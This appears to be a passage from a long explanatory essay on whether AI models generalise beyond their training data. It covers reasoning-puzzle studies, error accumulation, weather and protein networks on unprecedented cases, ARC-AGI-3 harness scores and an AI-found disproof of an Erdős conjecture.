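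Rarely used programming languages allow a similar test, because models have been trained on far less code in them. In Python, a program adds two numbers with a + b. Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language, has only eight commands, and none of them adds two numbers. The program [->+<] adds the number in the current cell to the one in the next cell by repeatedly subtracting one from the first and adding one to the second, until the first reaches zero. A model may fail to write this because it can't work out how to add by repeated counting, or only because it hasn't learned the language. Giving it the manual and letting it run its code would help distinguish these explanations. The task would still be harder than in Python, for people as well as for models.

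### Four puzzles that can grow

Shojaee and colleagues kept the rules of a puzzle fixed and increased its size. A program checked every move. They used four puzzles:

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
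| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is present | 11 for three pairs with a boat for two |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n blocks into a given stack | Roughly proportional to n |

The count for the Tower of Hanoi follows from its solution. To move n discs, a player moves the top n − 1 discs to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

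M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, always one less than a power of two. Eight discs take 255 moves and ten take 1,023.

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. The researchers tested several, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of different sizes, and took 25 answers from each model at each size. On small puzzles, versions of Claude and DeepSeek without the long chain of thought did as well as the reasoning versions or better. On medium puzzles, the reasoning versions did better. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight discs.

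The models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. The chains then became shorter, although most were well below the models' output limits. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues consider this a basic limit on how well such models can use extra computation.

Claude made the 31 moves for the five-disc Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly, but it failed the 11-move River Crossing puzzle with three pairs, typically by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing solutions are rarer on the internet, which would fit Cunningham's theory that models do well only on tasks similar to their training data. But the puzzles also differ in how much search they require, because a player who knows the recursive rule for the Tower of Hanoi always knows the next move,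 while a player of River Crossing has several plausible passengers to choose from on every trip.

Giving the models a solution algorithm barely helped on the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models have trouble carrying out the steps rather than finding the method. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence for this, because the algorithm supplied was a search that tries every move and backs up at dead ends, and writing out that search can take far more steps than the solution itself.

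### Output limits, impossible crossings and programs

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Lawsen (2025), who credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Shin (2025) describes the reply as satire in a later correction to a journal-club post, also titled *The Illusion of Thinking*. The reply's arithmetic and its point about the river crossings are still easy to check.

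Lawsen estimates that each Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write. Twelve discs would need about 41,000 tokens and 13 about 82,000, more than the 64,000 that Claude and DeepSeek were allowed. By this estimate, neither could have passed with 13 discs or more, whatever its ability. But eight discs need only about 2,600 tokens, so the limit can't explain a collapse there. Lawsen replies that models stop early to keep their answers short, and cites one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early doesn't explain the illegal moves, since with eight discs the first wrong move typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255.

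The complaint about River Crossing is stronger, because the first version of the Apple study counted it as a failure when models didn't solve puzzles that have no solution. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, instead of a list of all 32,767 moves. The models were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen says there were too few trials for a firm result. The experiment shows that the models can state the method, but they could have memorised it, because this program is a standard textbook exercise.

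In the revised version of November 2025, Shojaee and colleagues dropped Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and crossings with six or more pairs. They kept their conclusion because the collapse came at smaller sizes. They also defended the ban on programs, saying they wanted to test whether models can carry out steps themselves.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so no answer had to be long. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving discs back and forth within the rules but making no progress.

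On solvable crossings, the same model had little trouble with a boat for two, and it handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. The second result is less impressive than it sounds, because a simple pattern solves the puzzle. Two pairs cross and one pair returns, repeatedly, and nobody is ever without their own agent. After 98 round trips, the last two pairs cross, for a total of 197 one-way trips. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where no such simple pattern works, so the number of moves is a poor guide to how hard a puzzle is.

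### A missing method or accumulated slips

The occasional errors that make long sums come out wrong could also explain the collapse in accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi. The table uses a fixed chance of getting each move right.

| Discs | Moves | Whole answer right, at 99% per move | Whole answer right, at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
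| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0 | 2% |

Each extra disc roughly squares the chance of success, so accuracy falls steeply even though the model is no less reliable on each move.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Models had to give the first c moves for ten discs, which were labelled at random so that a memorised list of moves would be useless. Accuracy fell as c grew, and the results fitted a formula for how small random errors build up.

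Some of the Apple results are harder to explain by slips alone. Claude made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 discs, but after move 100 with 10. If the chance of a slip were the same on every move, adding discs shouldn't make the first one come earlier. Both findings could be right if the rate of slips is steady within one puzzle but higher in puzzles with more discs to track. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when the researchers made it always choose its most probable token. This rules out bad luck in picking tokens as the main cause, but the most probable token can itself be a mistake.

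Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the design to nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube, and to newer models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They report sudden falls in accuracy, often of more than 50 per cent. They reason that a model with a real algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden fall points to shallow pattern matching. The table above shows why this inference doesn't hold for the Tower of Hanoi.

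### Fresh problems for the models of 2026

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, avoided well-known puzzles altogether. They generated random functions of the form

y = a₁M₁ ⊕ a₂M₂ ⊕ … ⊕ a_gM_g ⊕ M_new

Each a is a switch that is 0 or 1, and each M equals 1 only if three particular bits out of 12 are all 1. The symbol ⊕ means that y is 1 when an odd number of the terms are 1. The model is given the first g terms and 32 examples. It must find which of the 220 possible sets of three bits the new term uses. To do so, it must calculate the known terms for every example and cancel them. Because the functions are random, the training data almost certainly don't contain the answers.

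The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to run code. The table shows how many of the completed answers were correct.

| Known terms | Sol, no code | Opus, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

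With 127 known terms, about half are switched on in each example, so the model has to evaluate roughly 2,000 in total. If every mistake ruins the answer, a success rate of 3 per cent corresponds to about one mistake in 580 evaluations. At the same error rate, a model would succeed about 66 per cent of the time with 15 terms and 0.1 per cent with 255, which is close to Opus's scores. The calculation is rough and fits Sol's scores less well, but it shows that a procedure that rarely makes mistakes could produce such a collapse.

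An experiment with smaller Qwen models suggests that the benefit comes from running the code. After a model solved one step with a program, the researchers let it keep the program but stopped it from running any more code. Its accuracy on the next step fell to near chance, even with three attempts to revise.

The collapse reported in 2025 therefore still affects these 2026 models when they do long calculations in text, but it almost disappears on this task when they can run code. A lookup table wouldn't benefit from an interpreter, because it would have no suitable program to run. The models must be able to turn an unfamiliar function into a working program, even if each part of that program is familiar.

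### A catalogue of failures and the successes

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a review by researchers at Caltech, Stanford and Carleton College, describes many other weaknesses. Models may change their answers when someone reorders the options or rephrases the question. They may also give too much weight to the first number they see, or use old information after the text has corrected it. Newer models pass many standard tests of inferring what another person believes, which GPT-3 largely failed, but small changes to the story can still mislead them.

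The review sorts failures into three kinds: those that come from a model's basic design or training, those limited to one area, and those that appear only when a problem changes slightly. Its explanations include attention that spreads too thinly on complicated tasks, biases in human writing, and training on the preferences of biased human raters. Some of these failures resemble well-known human ones. People's answers also depend on how a question is framed, so sensitivity to wording doesn't by itself show that a system works by lookup.

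Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, considers the review proof that the latest systems still have serious problems with reasoning. In *LLM "reasoning" continues to be deeply flawed*, he argues that developers should look for alternatives to language models. He discloses that Goodman once worked at his company. The review supports a narrower conclusion. It deliberately collects failures, so it can't show how common they are, and much of its evidence comes from old models, such as GPT-4 and o1-mini. Song and colleagues say they don't aim to settle whether models reason as people do.

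Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the collapse in the Apple study with reasoning models' gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and with a famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. Apple tested different models, so progress may explain some of the contrast. A single new solution can refute the claim that models never reason beyond stored answers. But in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, Marcus argued from the Apple study that models don't do so reliably, and judging that claim requires knowing how often they fail.

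## Weather and protein models outside their training range

Researchers can rarely check whether a test question is new to a leading language model. Networks that forecast the weather or predict how molecules fit together largely avoid this problem because they learn mostly from dated public archives, which researchers can search for anything similar to a test case. Researchers can then compare the predictions with later weather or laboratory measurements.

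A network could succeed at either task by adapting similar examples from its training data, but it would then fail when there are no similar examples.

### Training without the strongest cyclones

FourCastNet is a network that takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. It then uses that prediction as its next input. It learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

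Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether FourCastNet could learn from weak tropical cyclones how strong ones behave. Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers removed from the 1979 to 2015 training data the snapshots in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This removed about a quarter of the data, including all or nearly all storms in Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the hurricane scale. They trained five networks on the remaining data. For comparison, they trained five on all the data and five on data with a random quarter removed but every strong storm kept.

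The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, which corresponds to about Category 5. Networks trained on strong storms forecast the intensification fairly well, though they underestimated it. Networks trained without them predicted that storms would strengthen until they neared 988 hPa and then almost stop strengthening, with the pressure barely falling below 980 hPa. If a storm was already below 988 hPa when the forecast began, these networks predicted that it would weaken. Their forecasts moved back towards the intensities in their training data, whereas simple ReLU networks tend to continue in a straight line outside theirs.

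The networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather and in predicting the paths of the Category 5 storms, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers' data filtering may exaggerate the failure. They removed every snapshot below 988 hPa and the two before it, so no storm in the remaining data fell below that limit within the next 12 hours. A network trained on this data could learn that storms stop strengthening at that pressure, a pattern that would not appear in the full historical record.

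### Learning from storms elsewhere

The networks did much better when Sun and colleagues removed strong storms in only one ocean from the training data. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms still forecast that all the tested storms there would intensify, many to well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. Removing strong North Atlantic storms had a similar result. The networks evidently applied at least some of what they learned in one ocean to another, even though the inputs indirectly reveal location and could have let them learn separate rules for each ocean.

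This sharing didn't extend to storms of a different kind. The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms below 988 hPa at higher latitudes, but these didn't help the network predict strong tropical cyclones. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released as water vapour condenses, while higher-latitude storms get it from temperature differences between air masses, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two. The network seems to have learned how strong tropical cyclones develop in general, but not a law of air movement that covers both kinds of storm.

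*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines a natural case from April 2024, when the area around Dubai had 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. The most in the training data for that area was 33. The networks GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third network, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33.

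Similar storms with as much rain or more had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere during the training period. The researchers call learning from such storms "translocation", and they found no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker storms. Their evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment because they did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without those storms, which would have taken too much computing.

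### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third network, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, the leading physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A record meant a value more extreme than any in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. Counting each point on the map separately, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020.

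Across all days, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead the forecast is made). For record-breaking weather, HRES was more accurate than all three networks at almost every lead time. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft limit near the previous record.

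But a test restricted to days when records were broken ignores false alarms, so a forecaster could do well on it by predicting record heat every day. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested days when the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the problem further using forecasts for 2022 made one to ten days ahead. Its results imply the following numbers for every 100 heat records that occurred. Aurora is another weather network.

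| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES correctly forecast the most records but also raised by far the most false alarms. It generally scored best on a measure that counts only days with records. At longer lead times, the networks did better on a measure that penalises false alarms more than misses.

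The networks forecast few records partly because developers train them to minimise squared error, which leads them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 70 per cent chance of 36°C and a 30 per cent chance of 42°C, the best forecast by this measure is 37.8°C.

But averaging can't fully explain why HRES did better on record days. When the temperature reaches 42°C, the average forecast has a squared error of 17.6, while a forecast that picks one of the two temperatures at random, with the same odds, has a mean squared error of 25.2. So HRES must have had some other advantage. It may have had better information about those days, or it may have tended to forecast extremes, as its false alarms for heat suggest. The networks may also have forecast temperatures below the true average, which would be a real failure to extrapolate.

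A forecast that is too mild can still be informative if it is highest on the right days. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrected the scale of each model's forecasts without changing their order. GraphCast then beat HRES on every type of record and at every lead time tested. The correction used the same data as the test, so the comparison measures how much information the forecasts contained, not how well they would have served as warnings. Still, the result suggests that the soft limit is partly a problem of scale.

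### Networks that forecast a range of outcomes

Some newer networks produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, tested two of them, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat in 2022. They compared both networks with a physics-based ensemble, a set of runs that start from slightly different conditions.

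Depending on lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of heat records were hotter than every run in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen. On record days, the typical error of the average forecast was 1.4 to 2.9°C for the networks and 2.8 to 4.1°C for the physics-based ensemble. After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble matched the networks on both measures, but the networks still scored better on measures that also take false alarms into account.

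These results can be consistent with the missing-cyclone experiment. A record for one town in March may be an ordinary temperature somewhere else, so a network could forecast it using what it learned from other places. Some records may not be new to a network even locally, because the count uses data only up to 2017, while Aurora, for example, also trained on data from 2018 to 2020. The newer networks have closed the gap on local heat records in this test, but the test doesn't show whether they could forecast heat beyond anything in their training data worldwide.

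Evidence on cyclones has a similar limitation. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three recent networks on 178 tropical cyclones. The two in operational use beat the physics-based ensemble by a wider margin near cyclones than over the whole globe, but nobody had removed strong storms from the networks' training data. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025), Pangu-Weather, an older network, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly.

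### How a drug fits into a protein

Many drugs work by binding to a pocket in a protein. A molecule that binds this way is called a ligand, and its pose is the position and shape it takes in the pocket. Co-folding methods, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the protein's structure and the ligand's pose together. They learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of measured structures.

In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar methods on 2,600 structures released after the methods' training data ended in September 2021. A prediction counted as successful if the ligand's atoms were typically within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their true positions and the distances between ligand and protein were also accurate. The study first appeared as a preprint titled *Have protein-ligand co-folding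 methods moved beyond memorisation?*

The researchers scored each test structure's similarity to the training data from 0 to 100. They multiplied the share of the pocket that two structures have in common by the overlap between their ligands' poses. If the structures share 80 per cent of the pocket and the poses overlap by 50 per cent, the score is 40.

For all four methods, the success rate rose with similarity to the training data. Successes at low similarity mainly involved molecules related to more than 100 ligands in the training data, such as common cofactors, which help many proteins work. The difficulty was usually a new pose in a familiar kind of pocket. The protein was rarely the problem, since AlphaFold 3 modelled the shape of the pocket well for 92 per cent of the structures.

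The unfamiliar cases weren't harder in physical terms. A conventional docking program, which searches for a pose that scores well under approximate physical rules, did about equally well at every level of similarity when the researchers gave it the protein's true shape. A drug designer wouldn't have that shape in advance, so the comparison doesn't show that docking is better in practice.

Škrinjar and colleagues also built something close to a nearest-example store, which took the closest training structure, put the new ligand where the old one had been and made small adjustments. When the target closely resembled a training structure, this method did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3, especially when judged only by the ligand's position. It had an unfair advantage, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the closest structure. Even so, simple copying can explain much of AlphaFold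 3's success where it does best.

Standard tests can hide this dependence on similar examples. In the widely used PoseBusters set, 87 per cent of structures have a similarity above 50. Suppose a method succeeds on 90 per cent of structures above that threshold and 30 per cent of those below it. It would score 82 per cent on PoseBusters, but only 60 per cent on a set divided equally between the two groups.

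### Pockets that should no longer bind

Researchers can test whether a method has memorised a ligand's pose by changing the protein's binding pocket. A ligand stays in place because it fits the available space and nearby parts of the protein attract it. Replacing small amino acids with bulky ones, for example, can fill the space the ligand needs. A method that has learned the physics should then change its prediction, while one that has memorised the protein-ligand pair will return the old pose.

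Škrinjar and colleagues cite other researchers' work in which co-folding methods failed to account for mutations that should have disrupted binding. This is strong evidence that the methods rely on familiar combinations, but the task may also contribute to the failure. A co-folding method has to put the ligand somewhere, even if the real molecule wouldn't bind. The Protein Data Bank also contains few examples of failed binding for a method to learn from.

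More data of the same kind hasn't solved the problem. Boltz-2, a newer method, was trained on structures released up to June 2023, a later cutoff that added more than 25,000 entries. This gave many test structures closer matches in the training data, but Boltz-2 did not discernibly improve on its predecessor for structures with the same level of similarity to the training data.

Co-folding can still work well for new ligands in a suitable pocket. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* tested AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-2 on hundreds of new structures of one coronavirus protein. Each method placed more than half of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured positions, but all three failed to capture rare changes in the protein's shape.

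### Adding physics or simulated data

Škrinjar and colleagues found that physical rules can make predictions more plausible without making them more accurate. Across the four methods, 23.4 per cent of predictions put atoms of the ligand and protein too close together, and 16 per cent gave the ligand the wrong handedness, making it a different molecule. A version of Boltz-1 that uses physical rules to steer its predictions fixed most of these faults but was no better at finding the correct pose. Its success still depended on similarity to the training data.

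The cyclone experiment also gives reason to doubt that physical constraints are enough. In a tropical cyclone, the inward force from the pressure difference nearly balances the outward effects of rotation:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the storm's centre, V is the wind speed around it, g is the strength of gravity and f depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 obey this equation. FourCastNet's forecasts broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. Like the transformer trained on planetary orbits, the successful networks predicted well without the underlying law. Since they broke the equation too, enforcing it might not help the other networks forecast stronger storms.

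Simulated storms could supply the missing examples. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used gradient descent to find small changes to a weather model's starting conditions that would send Hurricane Fiona (2022) along a path like Hurricane Sandy's (2012). The altered storm's lowest pressure was more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal suggest using such storms as training data, though a simulated storm is only as realistic as the model that produces it. Sun and colleagues favour physics-based simulations, because networks haven't been shown to generate realistic extremes beyond their training data.

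Protein prediction has already benefited from another kind of data, the sequences of related proteins from different organisms. When two parts of a protein touch, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, so the sequences contain evidence about the shape. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins without ligands, compares these sequences. Škrinjar and colleagues note that it works even for difficult proteins with no similar structure in the archive. It does worse on proteins with few known relatives, and co-folding methods have no comparable evidence about ligands.

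### Similarity and language models

A network can apply what it learned in one place to another and still fail to extend it to stronger events of the same kind. Language models could have similar gaps, but they are much harder to test in this way. Sun and colleagues could train 25 FourCastNet networks because each took about seven days on four processors. Training that many leading language models isn't feasible.

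These failures may not carry over to language models. FourCastNet repeats one fixed calculation for every six hours of weather, while a language model can write out intermediate steps or run a program. Its training text also contains physical laws and explanations of how to use them. A language model asked about an unprecedented storm could run a physics-based simulation instead of predicting the storm directly.

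The protein studies also show that the measure of similarity Cunningham's theory needs is hard to choose. Developers often treat two proteins as different if less than 40 per cent of their sequences match. Škrinjar and colleagues found that this rule misses many pairs with the same shape, pocket and way of binding a ligand. A search for test questions in a language model's training text could fail in the same way, because two problems may share few words but have the same solution.

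## New puzzles and open mathematical problems

An unsolved problem has no solution to copy, whereas an altered version of a familiar problem may still resemble something in the training data. If a network solves an open problem, it therefore cannot have retrieved a stored answer, provided that no one had already solved the problem.

People have often mistaken known solutions for new ones. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found existing solutions in the literature. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a proof of another Erdős problem, posted at Christmas 2025 as a first for AI. Within hours, somebody pointed out that Erdős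 himself had settled the problem in 1977. A team led by Google DeepMind tried 700 problems listed as open, solved four, and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

Even a real solution may combine stored methods, but the model also needs some way to choose promising sequences of them. If mathematicians know 1,000 techniques and a proof uses six of them in order, there are 10¹⁸ possible sequences.

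### Measuring skill on unseen tasks

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a known task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns tasks that neither it nor its developers have seen. To do this, he created a set of grid puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Here is a small puzzle of the same kind, in which each number stands for a colour and 0 is an empty cell:

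```
Example 1         Example 2         Example 3         Test
0 0 0   0 0 0     0 0 2   0 0 2     0 2 0   0 2 0     1 0 0   ? ? ?
0 1 0 → 1 1 1     0 0 0 → 0 0 2     0 0 0 → 0 2 0     0 0 0 → ? ? ?
0 0 0   0 0 0     0 0 0   0 0 2     0 0 1   1 2 1     0 0 2   ? ? ?
```

A 1 fills its row, a 2 fills its column, and the cell where they cross is a 2. The answer has 1 1 2 in the top row and 0 0 2 in the other two rows. Copying the output of Example 3, the only one with both colours, would get eight of the nine cells wrong. Other puzzles have other rules, so a solver has to work out each rule from a few examples.

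The ARC Prize Foundation now runs these tests. The second version has harder grids, and ARC Prize reports that the winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24.0 per cent. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player must work out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it, and later levels add new mechanics.

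The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize set the baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. At least two people solved each game, so ARC Prize describes the games as 100 per cent solvable by humans. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

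### New games mistaken for old ones

In the first weeks after the March release, every leading model tested scored below 1 per cent on ARC Prize's hidden games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7, and examines 160 of their runs on the public games. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each game, used AI coding tools to compare it with the models' written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

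Both models often mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks, and wasted its actions testing that idea. In another game, Opus discovered by its sixth step that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two to aim the paint. In a third, it won the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets.

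The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* connects these failures with the view that language models interpolate between learned patterns. The confusion with Breakout fits that view well, since it resembles what a lookup table would do if it stored whole games and returned the nearest match. In the teleporting error, Opus instead formed a new theory from what it saw and failed to test it, so the problem was careless learning rather than retrieval.

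### Why Astra has two scores

Scores rose quickly after May. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in ARC Prize's July results. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. All these figures come from the Standard harness, a program that shows the model each screen and passes back its actions.

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and summarises the history when it grows too long. The table shows Astra's scores, in per cent, at several reasoning-effort settings.

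| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The model's parameters are the same in both columns, so the difference comes from how much of its earlier work the model can still use, not from a larger store of answers. OpenAI found the same effect in July, when similar changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Some of the failures in May may therefore have occurred because models had to work out the game again at every move. Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch story made this mistake.

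With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. Blind trial and error would have taken many more. In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and moving patrols as it encountered them. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against the screen, which let it correct itself in a way that a lookup table cannot.

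### General learning or practice

These results don't settle whether Astra has become better at learning in general or only at this kind of game. The scored games are hidden, but anyone can play 25 public ones, and a developer could build thousands of similar games for training. Outsiders don't know what Astra's training included.

The earlier versions of the test give some reason for caution. ARC Prize's results put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 98 per cent on the first version, but a preview of the same model scored 0.37 per cent on the third when that version was released. What the model had learned about grid puzzles helped it little in the games. Practice on the public games doesn't guarantee success on the hidden ones either. One contest entrant found that scores on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard results (ARC Prize, 2026).

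A better test would use a new kind of task, created after a model's training had ended and scored before any developer could practise on it. If Astra did well at the first attempt, practice on the format could not explain the result. ARC Prize considers Astra's result real progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence. All the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside games.

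### The unit distance problem

Open mathematical problems avoid the worry that a model has practised on near-identical tasks, since mathematicians had failed to solve them. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an unreleased model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

In a square grid of n points with unit spacing, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1. Each pair involves two points, so there are about 2n pairs at distance 1. Because 5 = 1² + 2², each point away from the edge also has eight others at distance √5, such as the one two steps along and one step up. Shrinking the grid until √5 becomes 1 therefore gives about 4n pairs. The number 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so there are 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid until √65 becomes 1 gives about 8n pairs.

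The number doubles because 65 = 5 × 13. If we write the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1, then

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Each prime of this kind adds a choice between two factors, so it doubles the number of neighbours. It also makes the distance longer, so the grid must be larger. Erdős showed that the best trade-off gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for some constant c. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement of points could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

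The model found arrangements that do. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, a paper by nine mathematicians, give a simplified proof. Instead of using more and more primes in one number system, they fix a prime, such as 101, and use a sequence of larger number systems. In these systems, a number has f complex coordinates instead of one, and f grows without limit. The prime 101 then splits into f pairs of factors, and each pair offers k + 1 options, where k is a fixed number. After allowing for combinations that don't work, this leaves at least

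u^f numbers, with u = (k + 1) / r²

whose size is exactly 1 in every coordinate. Here r is a constant that limits how complicated the number systems become. A theory from the 1960s guarantees that r can stay fixed while f grows.

The points come from the same number systems. The mathematicians take all the points in a region of fixed size and keep one coordinate of each, which gives a point in the plane. Adding one of the special numbers to a point moves it by exactly one unit, so a point has up to u^f partners. Some partners fall outside the region, but a large enough k makes up for this. The number of points n is at most a constant to the power f, so the number of partners per point grows at least as fast as a fixed power of n, which contradicts the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine, showed that there can be n^1.014 pairs for infinitely many n.

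The proof is very secure for a new result. Mathematicians have checked it, and *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every logical step. Both this version and a separate Lean version by another system take two earlier published theorems as given. It is less certain how the model found the proof. OpenAI says that a general-purpose model produced it without human guidance, but it has published only an abridged chain of thought.

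### How new the proof was

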